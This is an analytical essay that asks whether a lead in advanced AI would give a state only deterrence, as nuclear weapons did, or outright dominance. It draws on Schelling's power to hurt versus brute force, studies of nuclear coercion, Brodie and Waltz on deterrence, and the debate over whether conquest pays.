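# Does advanced AI give deterrence or dominance? A comparison with nuclear weapons

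## What power did nuclear weapons give states, and what did they withhold?

A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city. The United States built the first in 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and several other states followed. Nuclear weapons have let these states punish an attacker on a scale that no earlier weapon allowed, but none has used them to conquer a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own.

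Writers on artificial intelligence now ask whether a large lead in AI would have the same effect. It might only make the leading state more dangerous to attack, as nuclear weapons did. Or it might let that state disarm, outgrow or outthink a rival while staying safe from destruction itself, a power nuclear weapons never gave anyone. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that nuclear deterrence, while it lasts, limits how far even a technologically superior state can push a nuclear-armed rival. He also argued that if AI undermines deterrence, one state could gain unrivalled power to coerce others. Nobody has observed superhuman AI in a conflict between great powers, so the comparison has to start from the record of nuclear weapons.

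### The basic terms

A first strike is a nuclear attack on an opponent that has not yet used nuclear weapons, and a second strike is the nuclear response. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces can survive an attack to retaliate with unacceptable damage. Britain, for example, keeps its whole arsenal on submarines, so the submarine at sea could still retaliate if an enemy destroyed every base on British soil.

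A counterforce strike targets the opponent's nuclear forces, such as missile silos in North Dakota, rather than cities such as Chicago. If it leaves the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation, it is a disarming first strike. No state has ever attempted one against a nuclear-armed opponent.

Deterrence means dissuading an attack by threatening punishment that would outweigh the gain, as when the United States threatened nuclear retaliation for a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz distinguished deterrence from defence. France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts along the German border, was a defence that could stop an army but not hurt Germany. A purely deterrent force cannot stop an attack and works only by making the attacker fear retaliation.

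States can also use threats to make an opponent do something or stop doing it, which the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling called compellence. Waltz's example is Napoleon III, who threatened to bombard Tripoli unless the Ottoman government gave Roman Catholics control of the holy places in Palestine. A weapon that is good for deterrence may be poor for compellence, because the threat to use it may be harder to believe. A defender's threat of nuclear retaliation is easy to believe when an invader has put its survival at risk. A state that demands a province it has always lived without will find it harder to convince anyone that it would destroy cities to get it.

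Mutual vulnerability means that each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first. By the 1970s, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have saved its own cities by attacking. Waltz uses a similar phrase, the mutual vulnerability of *forces*, for a far more dangerous situation in which each side could destroy the other's weapons in a single surprise attack, and so has a reason to attack before the other does.

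Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that under mutual vulnerability, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. He pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and that the United States is far ahead in conventional arms, yet it has only limited leverage over anything Russia regards as vital.

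### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons from August 1945 until the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. This monopoly is the closest nuclear parallel to the imagined case of one country getting superhuman AI first. On paper, the United States could threaten to destroy Soviet cities, and the Soviet Union had no means of destroying American ones.

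The arsenal behind that threat was tiny. Working from declassified files, the historian David Alan Rosenberg counted nine bombs in July 1946, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty in July 1948. They were stored unassembled, and putting one together took 39 men about two days. Through 1948, only about thirty bombers could carry them, all from one bomb group in New Mexico.

By the spring of 1949 the American nuclear stockpile had grown, and planners had a scheme for bombing seventy Soviet cities. A committee of officers under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated what would happen if every bomb reached its target. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe and the Middle East. So even with a nuclear monopoly, American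 leaders had to fear that the Soviet Union would retaliate by invading their allies with conventional forces.

The United States never used its nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, largely because bombing alone would not have been enough. The Soviet Union had no nuclear force to strike, only a research programme at sites that American intelligence knew little about, and it could have restarted that programme after the bombing stopped. Keeping it disarmed would have meant occupying it, at a time when the United States had cut its own forces from about twelve million people to about one and a half million. American intelligence also overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb, judging in mid-1949 that the most probable date was 1953. Some Americans argued for preventive war, but they never persuaded the government.

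Short of war, the American monopoly on the bomb seems to have won few concessions from the Soviet Union. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a foreign ministers' conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more accommodating, but he came home without an agreement. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. It tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and in February 1948 Communists took power in Czechoslovakia. That June it blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber used at Hiroshima, but these were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade eleven months later, after an airlift had kept the city supplied and a Western counter-embargo had begun to hurt. The bomb may have helped keep the Soviet army out of Western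 Europe during those years, but nobody can prove it did without showing that Stalin meant to attack, and that can't be shown.

The best candidate for a successful nuclear threat is the 1946 crisis over Azerbaijan, a province of Iran. Soviet troops had occupied northern Iran during the war and were due to leave by 2 March 1946, but they stayed until May to support a separatist government in the province. Waltz held that nuclear threats had more effect when only one country could make them, and he cited this crisis as a case in which Truman's threats *may* have made the Soviet troops leave.

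Truman claimed in 1952 that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but the White House then explained that he had used the word loosely. Historians have looked for the message and not found it, though the files do contain an ordinary diplomatic protest. James Thorpe, writing in 1978, called the ultimatum a myth. Stalin also had other reasons to withdraw his troops from Iranian Azerbaijan. Iran had taken its complaint to the new United Nations Security Council, and its prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, had agreed to an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament rejected after the troops left. Stalin may still have had the bomb in mind, but Azerbaijan is weak evidence that a nuclear monopoly makes threats work.

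### Do nuclear states coerce better?

One case proves little either way, so political scientists have compared large numbers of cases. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann collected the largest relevant sample and published their findings in an article, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), and at greater length in a book chapter, *Standoffs* (2017).

The data cover 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which at least one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened force if it did not. They exclude demands between states already at war. Some threats came from several states at once, which makes 242 pairs of challenger and target. In 49 of those pairs, the challenger had nuclear weapons. A threat counts as successful only if the target gave in to every demand and the challenger did not use force to get its way. The data include the pre-nuclear years to show how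 often threats work without nuclear weapons.

| | Nuclear challenger | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| Threats that succeeded when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other cases) |
| Predicted success, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| Predicted success against a non-nuclear target | 24% | 40% (non-nuclear challengers) |
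| Challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% (non-nuclear challengers) |

The first two rows are raw counts, and the gaps in them are unlikely to be due to chance. The third row comes from a statistical model that controls for conventional strength, the stakes and the history between the two states, and its gap could easily be due to chance. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore claim only that nuclear weapons do not help, not that they hurt. Their caution is justified, since the nuclear side of the comparison contains just ten successes, from seven crises. Their result did not change when they counted warheads instead of recording only whether a state had any, dropped the cases before 1945, or accepted partial compliance or a small amount of fighting as success.

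Their explanation has three parts. First, coercers usually want something they could seize, such as territory or a hostage, and nuclear weapons are bad for seizing things. Second, using the weapons as punishment would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. Third, the coercer's own survival is hardly ever at stake, so its demand is rarely important enough to justify those consequences. In 1979 Iran held American diplomats whom it could have released with little harm to itself, and the United States' nuclear arsenal did not help to free them.

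These failures don't depend on retaliation, since most of the targets had no nuclear weapons. A state can be safe from nuclear retaliation and still not get what it demands, because its most powerful weapon is unsuited to enforcing the demand. Anyone who expects AI to give dominance therefore has to show more than that the leading state would be safe from retaliation.

The sample of threats by nuclear-armed states includes no American threat before 1961, so it misses the whole period of the American nuclear monopoly, including the crises over Azerbaijan and Berlin. The 16 per cent success rate "under monopoly" comes from nuclear states facing non-nuclear ones, mostly in later decades when other nuclear powers existed.

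Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), published in the same journal in the same month, reached the opposite conclusion. Kroenig examined twenty crises, from Korea in 1950 to the standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001, and found that the side with more warheads tended to prevail.

His theory starts from brinkmanship, Schelling's idea that a state can make an unbelievable threat believable by gradually letting a crisis get out of hand. No leader would deliberately start a nuclear war over Berlin, but a leader might accept some chance of stumbling into one. Suppose, for illustration, that winning the dispute is worth 10, conceding is worth nothing, and a nuclear war means a loss of 70. Standing firm makes sense as long as the chance of war stays below 10/(10 + 70), or 12.5 per cent. If a larger arsenal could reduce the loss to 50 by destroying more of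 the enemy's weapons before launch, the limit would rise to 10/(10 + 50), or about 16.7 per cent. On this account, superiority matters even when both sides have a second-strike capability, because the superior side can accept slightly more risk and the other side concedes first.

An NDU Press review (2018) of Kroenig's later book asked whether any leader would think a dispute worth 50 million casualties but not 70 million. The theory only requires a leader who sees 50 million as a smaller loss than 70 million when deciding how much risk to run. If the leader sees both as the end of the country, the two limits in the example are the same and the advantage disappears. Robert Jervis made much the same point in 1984, arguing that superiority gives little leverage without the ability "to protect one's civilization" (quoted by the Stimson Center).

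### Why the two studies disagree

The two sides argued sharply on a blog in March 2013. Kroenig (2013) called the Sechser and Fuhrmann data untested and the results bizarre. He objected that almost nothing in the data predicted success, and that the few factors that did seemed to favour weak states, since in some of the models states did better with less conventional power and without nuclear weapons.

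Success rates may hide the effects of both military strength and nuclear weapons, because strong states can ask for more. If a powerful challenger demands a province where a weak one would have demanded an apology, the two may fail equally often. Downes and Glaser (2024) raise a related problem in *Compelling with the Bomb*. States decide whether to enter a crisis and whether to stay in it, so the two that remain when it escalates are likely to be fairly well matched in combined commitment and capability. A target that expected to lose may have given way before anyone issued a threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann addressed this problem with a second model that estimates both whether a threat occurs and whether it works, and their results changed little. They also found that nuclear states made fewer demands over territory or leadership than other states did, 51 per cent against 72. These findings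 help, but no statistical correction can detect concessions that left no record.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) made two objections to Kroenig in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II*. The much weaker one is that the superior side won only ten of his twenty crises, which they likened to a coin flip. Their own table weakens this objection, because eight of the other ten crises had no winner and the inferior side won alone in only two. The superior side was a winner in ten of the twelve crises that anyone won.

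The better objection is about what "winning" means. Kroenig took his outcomes from the International Crisis Behavior project, a general database of crises, most of which involve no coercive threat. It lists the 1964 Congo hostage crisis as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because American aircraft carried the Belgian paratroopers who freed the hostages and Moscow denounced the operation, though neither superpower had threatened the other. It also counts the 1995 Taiwan Strait crisis as an American victory, presumably because China did not attack, which would be a success for deterrence. Without a few such cases, the record of ten out of twelve would no longer be impressive.

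The studies also address different questions, a point the dispute rather obscured. Kroenig compares two nuclear-armed states and asks whether the bigger arsenal helps. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states with the bomb to states without it, and only a handful of the nuclear threats they study were aimed at nuclear-armed states. Both could in principle be right. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues more generally that nuclear crises do not all follow the same logic, so results will depend on which cases researchers choose and how they code outcomes.

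Later work has challenged Kroenig's finding. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins and colleagues reanalysed his data and found that the result did not hold under other reasonable choices of coding and model. They point instead to an assured second-strike capability. According to *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, Logan also reworked the models and found that superiority was not a significant factor. Logan objected to the raw warhead counts as well, because in one year barely half of more than 11,000 American strategic warheads were thought to be loaded on delivery systems.

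The evidence leans towards the sceptics, though it leaves out any unspoken concessions. Who is right may not matter much for the comparison with AI, because even Kroenig claims only that nuclear superiority improves a state's odds in a contest of risk, not that it lets the state dictate terms to a rival that can still destroy it.

### Two kinds of advantage

A deterrence-type advantage makes a state dangerous to attack but does not let it impose its will on an equally armed rival. Missile submarines that an enemy cannot find are the standard example. A dominance-type advantage lets a state impose its will on a rival without exposing itself to unacceptable punishment. A reliable disarming first strike would come close, provided that the attacker could then get what it wanted from the victim. The American nuclear monopoly fell short of dominance even though the Soviet Union had no bomb. The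 Soviet army could punish the United States by attacking its allies, and a few dozen bombs could not force Moscow to give up Eastern Europe.

Superhuman AI means AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at most cognitive work, including research and planning. Many writers call it superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI). However, most of the AGI definitions in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) require only human-level or better performance across a general range of tasks, with some autonomy.

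## What is the difference between the power to hurt and the power to take, and which would AI give?

A state that wants a province can send an army to seize it, or it can threaten so much damage that the owner hands it over. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling called the first method brute force and said the second relies on the power to hurt. Nuclear weapons gave states an enormous power to hurt and very little power to take. Whether AI could give dominance depends largely on which of these powers it would increase.

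### Schelling's distinction

Brute force depends on strength, so an army that wants a hill has to overcome the troops on it, whatever those troops want. A threat to hurt works only if the victim wants to avoid the harm, so whoever makes it has to know what the victim values and fears. Equally strong armies can also keep each other from winning, but their countries can still destroy each other's cities.

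Unlike brute force, which succeeds when a state uses it, the power to hurt works best when its owner holds it in reserve. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, but Schelling argued that violence had still made the Danes submit, because they knew what Germany could do to them. Similarly, a kidnapper gets paid for returning the hostage alive and loses his leverage if he kills the hostage.

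For such a threat to work, the victim has to know what the other side wants and be able to do it. It also has to believe that the pain will come if it refuses and will not come if it gives in, because a victim that expects to be hurt either way has no reason to comply. Giving in also has to be less bad for the victim than the punishment. Schelling therefore saw coercion as a vicious kind of bargaining.

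Brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". It can expel people, kill them or lock them out, but it cannot make them work. In Schelling's example, a police officer can knock a man unconscious, but to make him walk to jail, the officer needs a hold that hurts when the man resists and stops hurting when he complies.

The difference often lies more in the purpose of an act than in the weapon. Early in his career, Genghis Khan killed defeated enemies so they could never threaten him again, which was brute force. Later he drove captives, including women, children and old men, ahead of his army, so that anyone who resisted would have to kill them first.

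### What was new about nuclear weapons

Schelling thought nuclear weapons were new because they made it quick to kill a whole population. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and he thought the United States could have exterminated its people without nuclear weapons if it had wanted to and had kept going long enough. With nuclear weapons, a government could do this within hours, in the heat of a war, even if it would never have persisted for the years it would otherwise take.

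Nuclear weapons also let a state devastate a country without first defeating its army. In earlier wars, an army usually had to win before it could inflict its worst harm on the enemy's people. German soldiers in the First World War could not reach most French civilians without first breaking through the Allied lines. Bombers could fly past the front in the Second World War, but conventional bombs did too little damage to settle the war in Europe. Hitler's V-2 rocket could hit London, but in Schelling's view it lacked only a powerful enough warhead. A state that defeats a nuclear-armed enemy's army can still be devastated by that enemy's missiles.

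Schelling added that this holds only if neither side can disarm the other by striking first. Two gunfighters can each kill the other, but if one is faster, only the slower one dies. Likewise, if a state could destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched, only that state would have the power to hurt.

The political scientist James Fearon applied Schelling's argument to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He wrote that AI may produce new ways to harm a distant population, but that these would only add to the danger nuclear-armed states already pose to each other. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and American superiority has not forced it to give up its nuclear programme. If Fearon is right, a state that used AI only to hurt more people, or to do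 so more cheaply, would gain little over a nuclear-armed rival. To dominate that rival, it would have to stop the rival from retaliating.

### What the predictions of AI dominance claim

The best-known term for such an outcome is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the whole world. Bostrom defined it by its result, so it covers winning by disarming rivals, by outgrowing them or in some other way.

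Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, defines a decisive strategic advantage more narrowly, as the ability to put every other state's nuclear arsenal out of action at once and escape unacceptable damage in return. This definition is easier to test, but it leaves out whether the state could then get its way. The United States often could not during its nuclear monopoly.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much bolder and more detailed case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He imagined billions of automated scientists making a century of military progress in less than a decade. His example was the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a twenty-to-thirty-year technological lead lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence,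 or perhaps even months, could be just as decisive.

Aschenbrenner thought such a lead would probably be enough even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He concluded that the leading state could destroy a rival's military power without taking significant casualties.

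The Gulf War supports only part of this argument. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition aimed to drive its army out of Kuwait, which brute force could do. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The United States took Baghdad in 2003 after a few weeks of conventional war, then fought an insurgency for years. A technological lead large enough to destroy a country's army may not be enough to govern the country.

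In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later found Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. That record is weak evidence about his military claims, which no war has tested.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more careful about nuclear weapons, and distinguish two levels of advantage that an AI-designed "superweapon" might give. With *subnuclear dominance*, a state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Their examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys critical infrastructure, devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and the next generation of drones. With a *strategic monopoly*, a state could escape nuclear deterrence and do as it liked with its rivals. That would take something like sensors that can find submarines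 anywhere in the oceans, a way to locate every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

Subnuclear dominance would matter a great deal to countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon expects AI to help states take territory from them, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and perhaps to take marginal territory from nuclear-armed states too. But "subdue" is too strong for what subnuclear dominance could do to a nuclear-armed rival, which could still destroy the stronger state's cities if its survival were at stake. Against such a rival, only a strategic monopoly would be a dominance-type advantage.

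### Which capabilities hurt and which take?

The predictions mix capabilities that work in very different ways. The table sorts five of these capabilities, assuming that AI makes each one highly effective and that the rival starts with a second-strike capability.

| Capability | Does it hurt or take? | Can the rival still retaliate? |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the rival's nuclear forces | Takes: it removes weapons by force | No, if too few survive to do unacceptable damage |
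| Occupation and policing by machines | Both: it holds territory and punishes resistance | Yes |
| Sabotage of power, water or transport | Both: it harms civilians and weakens the army | Yes, unless it also cuts off the nuclear forces |
| Mass persuasion | Neither: it changes what people want | Yes, though the rival may no longer wish to |
| Control of vital supplies | Both: it causes hardship and slows industry | Yes |

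Only the first capability directly removes the rival's power to retaliate. But a disarmed country still has its government, factories and territory, and it can keep refusing demands. To gain anything more, the attacker has to occupy the country or threaten to hurt it. Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings give some reason to doubt that threats alone would be enough.

But AI might make threats more effective. Aschenbrenner imagined drone swarms that could threaten all opposing leaders, officials and their families with instant death. A government that would never destroy a city over a trade dispute might well threaten to kill a minister over one. Leaders who would have to die to protect their country might also give in sooner than leaders who could shelter in a bunker. Such swarms would increase the power to hurt, but they would be safe to use only against a rival that could not retaliate. A nuclear-armed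 state could treat an attack on its leaders as an attack on the country and arrange in advance for others to retaliate.

Mass persuasion fits neither of Schelling's categories. A threat makes one of the victim's choices more painful without changing what the victim wants, whereas successful persuasion would change what it wants. A rival whose leaders had come to agree with the attacker would have no reason to retaliate. If AI could do this reliably, an attacker could gain dominance without facing the retaliation that deters nuclear attack. Fearon considers control over the opinions of huge majorities fanciful and expects more distrust and division instead.

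### Do cyberattack and economic pressure fit?

The same attack can hurt civilians and act as brute force against their government. If a cyberattack shuts down a country's electricity, people suffer without heating or working hospitals, while the high command loses strength because trains stop and factories close. Schelling noticed the same difference in the air raids on London in 1940. The bombs could terrify Londoners into leaving, but to Churchill they were mainly a source of inefficiency, since they damaged transport and made people late for work.

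Cyberattack has weaknesses in both roles. When it is used as brute force, its effects tend to wear off. Fearon points out that disabling a rival's nuclear command systems would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up by destroying the weapons or overthrowing the government.

A cyberattack is hard to hold in reserve as a threat. A state can parade a missile through its capital without making it less useful, but if it shows a rival how it would break into their power grid, the rival can fix the vulnerability. If it gives no details, the rival may not believe it. A secret attack doesn't coerce, because the victim doesn't know who is hurting it or what would make them stop. AI could make the threat easier to demonstrate by finding new vulnerabilities faster than the rival can fix them. The attacker could then reveal one from time to time and still have others to use.

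Economic pressure is just as mixed. In the preface to his book, reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), Schelling wrote that boycotts, strikes and lockouts rest on the power to hurt. But he also noted that nobody was ever quite clear what the blockades of the two world wars were for. They might make war unendurable for civilians or weaken the enemy's forces by starving the economy that supported them, and governments saw no need to choose.

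The choice between brute force and coercion would matter more with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on how many advanced AI chips a country has and how capable its AI systems are. A state that stops selling chips to a rival only to slow its progress is using something close to brute force, because it needs no cooperation from the rival and demands nothing. If it offers to resume sales in exchange for a concession, it is coercing, which works only if the rival believes that sales will resume. A state that tries to do both will probably coerce badly, because a rival that expects the ban to stay whatever it does has no reason to concede.

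The distinction therefore holds if it is applied to uses and effects rather than tools. It also helps explain why neither tool can be expected to give dominance over a nuclear-armed state. Both leave the victim time and means to hit back, and a desperate victim may do so. After the United States cut off most of Japan's oil in 1941, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor rather than give up its conquests in China.

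### Does conquest pay?

Occupation is the hardest kind of taking because a conqueror usually wants things that people have to provide, such as taxes, working factories or an obedient government. Conquerors have therefore needed soldiers to hold the territory and local officials, police and workers to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the effect of a sole possessor of superintelligence to that of the conquistadors on the Aztecs, but even the conquistadors fought alongside tens of thousands of local allies.

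Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, found that ruthless invaders could repress opposition and compel industrial societies to collaborate. He studied the German occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and the Soviet Union's dealings with Eastern Europe. Many scholars had concluded by the 1990s that conquering a modern country was no longer profitable. They argued that nationalism would make people resist, and that the conqueror would spend more on suppressing strikes, sabotage and uprisings than it could extract.

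Liberman thought that modernisation could even help the conqueror. City workers do not grow their own food, so an occupier can make them choose between working and starving, and modern technology makes them easier to watch. He estimated, conservatively in his view, that a conquered economy was worth half as much to a great power as a committed ally's economy. His calculations leave out the cost of the war and any punishment by other states, and he accepted that conquest usually loses money once these are included.

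In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) found two problems with Liberman's evidence. First, Liberman could study only countries that an invader had managed to conquer and exploit, and these may have been the ones least inclined to resist. Germany got a great deal out of occupied France, but it might have got far less out of Britain. Second, the only case from after 1945, the Soviet empire, was also the weakest. By one estimate the empire cost as much as 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of that spent in Eastern Europe.

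Brooks also argued that advanced economies had become less rewarding to conquer even if nobody resisted. Much of their wealth is in the skills of their people, some of whom will flee. An occupier can see whether a miner is digging, but it cannot easily tell whether an engineer is solving a problem or shirking. If it supervises the engineer closely, it will probably get fewer new ideas. Investors will not risk money where a conqueror might confiscate it. And production now crosses so many borders that an invader might capture a factory that makes car transmissions but have no engines.

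Brooks admitted that there were too few recent cases to test his theory strongly. But his argument is mostly about the long run, while Liberman's best evidence comes from occupations that lasted a few years. Both could be right if a brutal occupier can profit from stripping an advanced economy but cannot keep it inventive. The occupier seems unlikely to solve this problem by gaining popular acceptance, since *Victory without peace*, an article on why some conquests turn into guerrilla wars, argues that conquerors cannot expect to win over a population they have defeated.

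### If machines replaced soldiers and collaborators

Cheap robotic police would strengthen Liberman's side of the debate. Repression has always needed many willing people, who must be paid and sometimes refuse orders. Aschenbrenner expected millions of robotic police, loyal to a single leader, to remove the danger of coups and popular revolt. He was writing about a dictator's own country, but the same machines could presumably work abroad.

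An occupier would still have to build the machines and maintain them in hostile cities, where people would try to jam, hack or burn them. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm becomes a military force only after factories, training and thousands of smaller decisions. Nobody has yet run an occupation with such machines.

Machines that could also do the work would weaken most of what Brooks said about skilled labour. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could turn capital into labour, since many capable AI agents together would rival a skilled workforce. A conqueror could then use AI in place of local engineers, so it wouldn't matter much if they had fled. Production across borders would still be an obstacle, because a captured chip factory would need equipment and chemicals from other countries.

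However, the same machines would make conquest less necessary. A state with almost unlimited artificial labour could build factories at home instead of stealing them. It could not make more land or mineral deposits, so if it still wanted to conquer anything, it might want the territory itself, as conquerors did when most wealth came from farming.

This would be bad for the people living there. Schelling observed that live captives have often been worth more than dead enemies, because a conqueror could bargain with them or put them to use. If machines did all the work, the conqueror would have much less reason to bargain and could drive people out by brute force alone. But a nuclear-armed country that expected such treatment would have very little to lose by retaliating, so its threat to retaliate would be credible.

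## Why did Brodie and Waltz expect nuclear rivals to keep the peace?

The best-known argument that nuclear-armed rivals will avoid war is that each fears the other's retaliation. The American strategist Bernard Brodie set it out in 1946 as advice on how the United States could prevent an atomic war. Waltz later turned it into a prediction, and by 1981 he expected nuclear weapons to make new rivals as cautious as the superpowers had been. Both men relied on conditions that AI might upset, so the comparison depends on what those conditions were and whether they ever held.

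### Brodie and the purpose of armed force

When the United States bombed Hiroshima, Brodie was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he stopped working on sea power within days and began a book about the new weapon. He edited the book, *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), and wrote two of its chapters. Wolfers and other colleagues wrote the rest.

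Brodie argued that nobody could defend a city against atomic bombs. On 28 August 1944, London's best day against German V-1 flying bombs, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England, and the other four reached London. If those four had been atomic bombs, they would have ruined the city. A defence against ordinary bombs is good enough if the city can keep working, but a defence against atomic bombs has to stop every one, and Brodie saw no prospect of that. An attacker could also lose most of its bombs and still succeed. If it had 5,000 and needed 500 to destroy an enemy's industry, it could lose nine out of ten.

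In his second chapter, *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), Brodie argued that the atomic bomb favored aggressors only if they did not have to fear retaliation. He was answering the many people who had concluded that the bomb was made for surprise attack. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed it, had called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie reasoned that a country would gain very little by destroying its enemy's cities if it lost its own two days later. Even if it went on to win the war, it would suffer far more destruction than any defeated country in history. A good chance of retaliation, or even the belief that there was one, would be enough to deter an attack.

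Brodie wrote that the main purpose of the American military had always been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". The military therefore needed a force that could retaliate after the country had lost its cities. He proposed spreading the bombs and their carriers over many remote sites, underground where possible, with their own communications. Because the attack might have killed the government, the force's commander would have the authority to retaliate once he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country. Brodie also noted that an enemy cannot plot a fleet at sea on a map. The US Navy used the same principle when it sent its first nuclear-missile submarine on patrol in 1960.

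### Why a bigger arsenal stopped mattering

Elsewhere in the book, Brodie supposed that 2,000 bombs could destroy either side's economy. If so, a country with 6,000 would hardly be better off than one with 2,000. The extra bombs would have little left to destroy, and they would not protect the country unless they could hit the enemy's bombs before launch.

Industrial strength would count for less too. The United States had outproduced Germany and Japan over several years, but in an atomic war it could lose its cities within days and would have to fight with the weapons it already had.

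Brodie thought one country might still get so far ahead in aircraft or rockets that it could deliver its own bombs and keep out most of the enemy's. He expected such a lead to matter until both sides reached a certain common technical level, after which further progress might matter little. A monopoly was more dangerous, because a country that could use the bomb without fear of retaliation in kind would be tempted to attack.

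Brodie expected restraint only if each side could retaliate, and even then he was not sure it would last. Hitler had gained territory without fighting by relying on other countries' horror of war. The bomb might encourage the same kind of blackmail, and a series of such gains could end in a war nobody wanted.

### Waltz's first cause: only two great powers

Waltz thought the peace since 1945 had two separate causes, bipolarity and nuclear weapons. In a bipolar system, two great powers are far stronger than the rest, and he expected this to make war less likely even without nuclear weapons.

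Waltz first made this case in his 1964 essay *The Stability of a Bipolar World*. With only two world powers, neither could dismiss trouble in a distant region as another power's problem, so each would resist small gains by the other before they became large ones. Waltz therefore found the frequent crises of the early Cold War rather reassuring, because he thought a crisis now was better than a war later. The two powers were also strong enough to absorb big changes elsewhere. When China sided with the Soviet Union and then quarrelled with it, for example, neither superpower's survival was in danger.

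In 1981, Waltz added that when there are two great powers, each knows who its opponent is, whereas in the older system of several great powers it was often unclear who threatened whom and who would respond. Britain and France had abandoned Czechoslovakia, which was well armed and easier to defend than Poland, so Hitler was surprised when they went to war for Poland in 1939.

Each superpower can also balance the other by its own efforts, and a country can usually judge its own strength better than its allies' loyalty. In 1978, the Soviet Union paid for more than 90 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending, and the United States paid for about 60 per cent of NATO's, followed by West Germany with 11.5 per cent. Losing an ally to the other side would not have crippled either superpower. Smaller powers could not catch up by pooling their nuclear weapons, because using them might be suicidal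 and no government would leave that decision to another.

Brodie had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He cited the economist Jacob Viner, who thought a bipolar system was dangerous because each power knows who its main rival is. Both views are plausible. With only one possible enemy, a government is less likely to be wrong about who will fight, but it may also see every move by that enemy as a threat.

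The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 offered a rough test of whether bipolarity or nuclear weapons mattered more. Bipolarity ended, and the nuclear powers still did not fight a major war. About two decades later, in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz credited nuclear weapons and claimed that states that have them have never fought one another. The test is weak because the United States was so far ahead after the Soviet collapse that few states could have challenged it, with or without nuclear weapons.

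The claim is also too broad. Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other on their border in 1969. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and they exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. Waltz's theory allows for such fighting, because he did not expect nuclear threats to protect disputed territory. The record better supports the narrower claim that no nuclear state has tried to conquer another.

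### Waltz's second cause: the cost of war is easy to see

Governments often go to war because they misjudge how it will end. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War against Russia in 1854 expecting an easy victory. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 although it could win only if several unlikely things happened. To predict the result of a conventional war, a government has to estimate the strength of both armies, the loyalty of allies and the course of campaigns, and sometimes only fighting can show who is stronger. A government that guesses wrong can still expect the damage to be limited.

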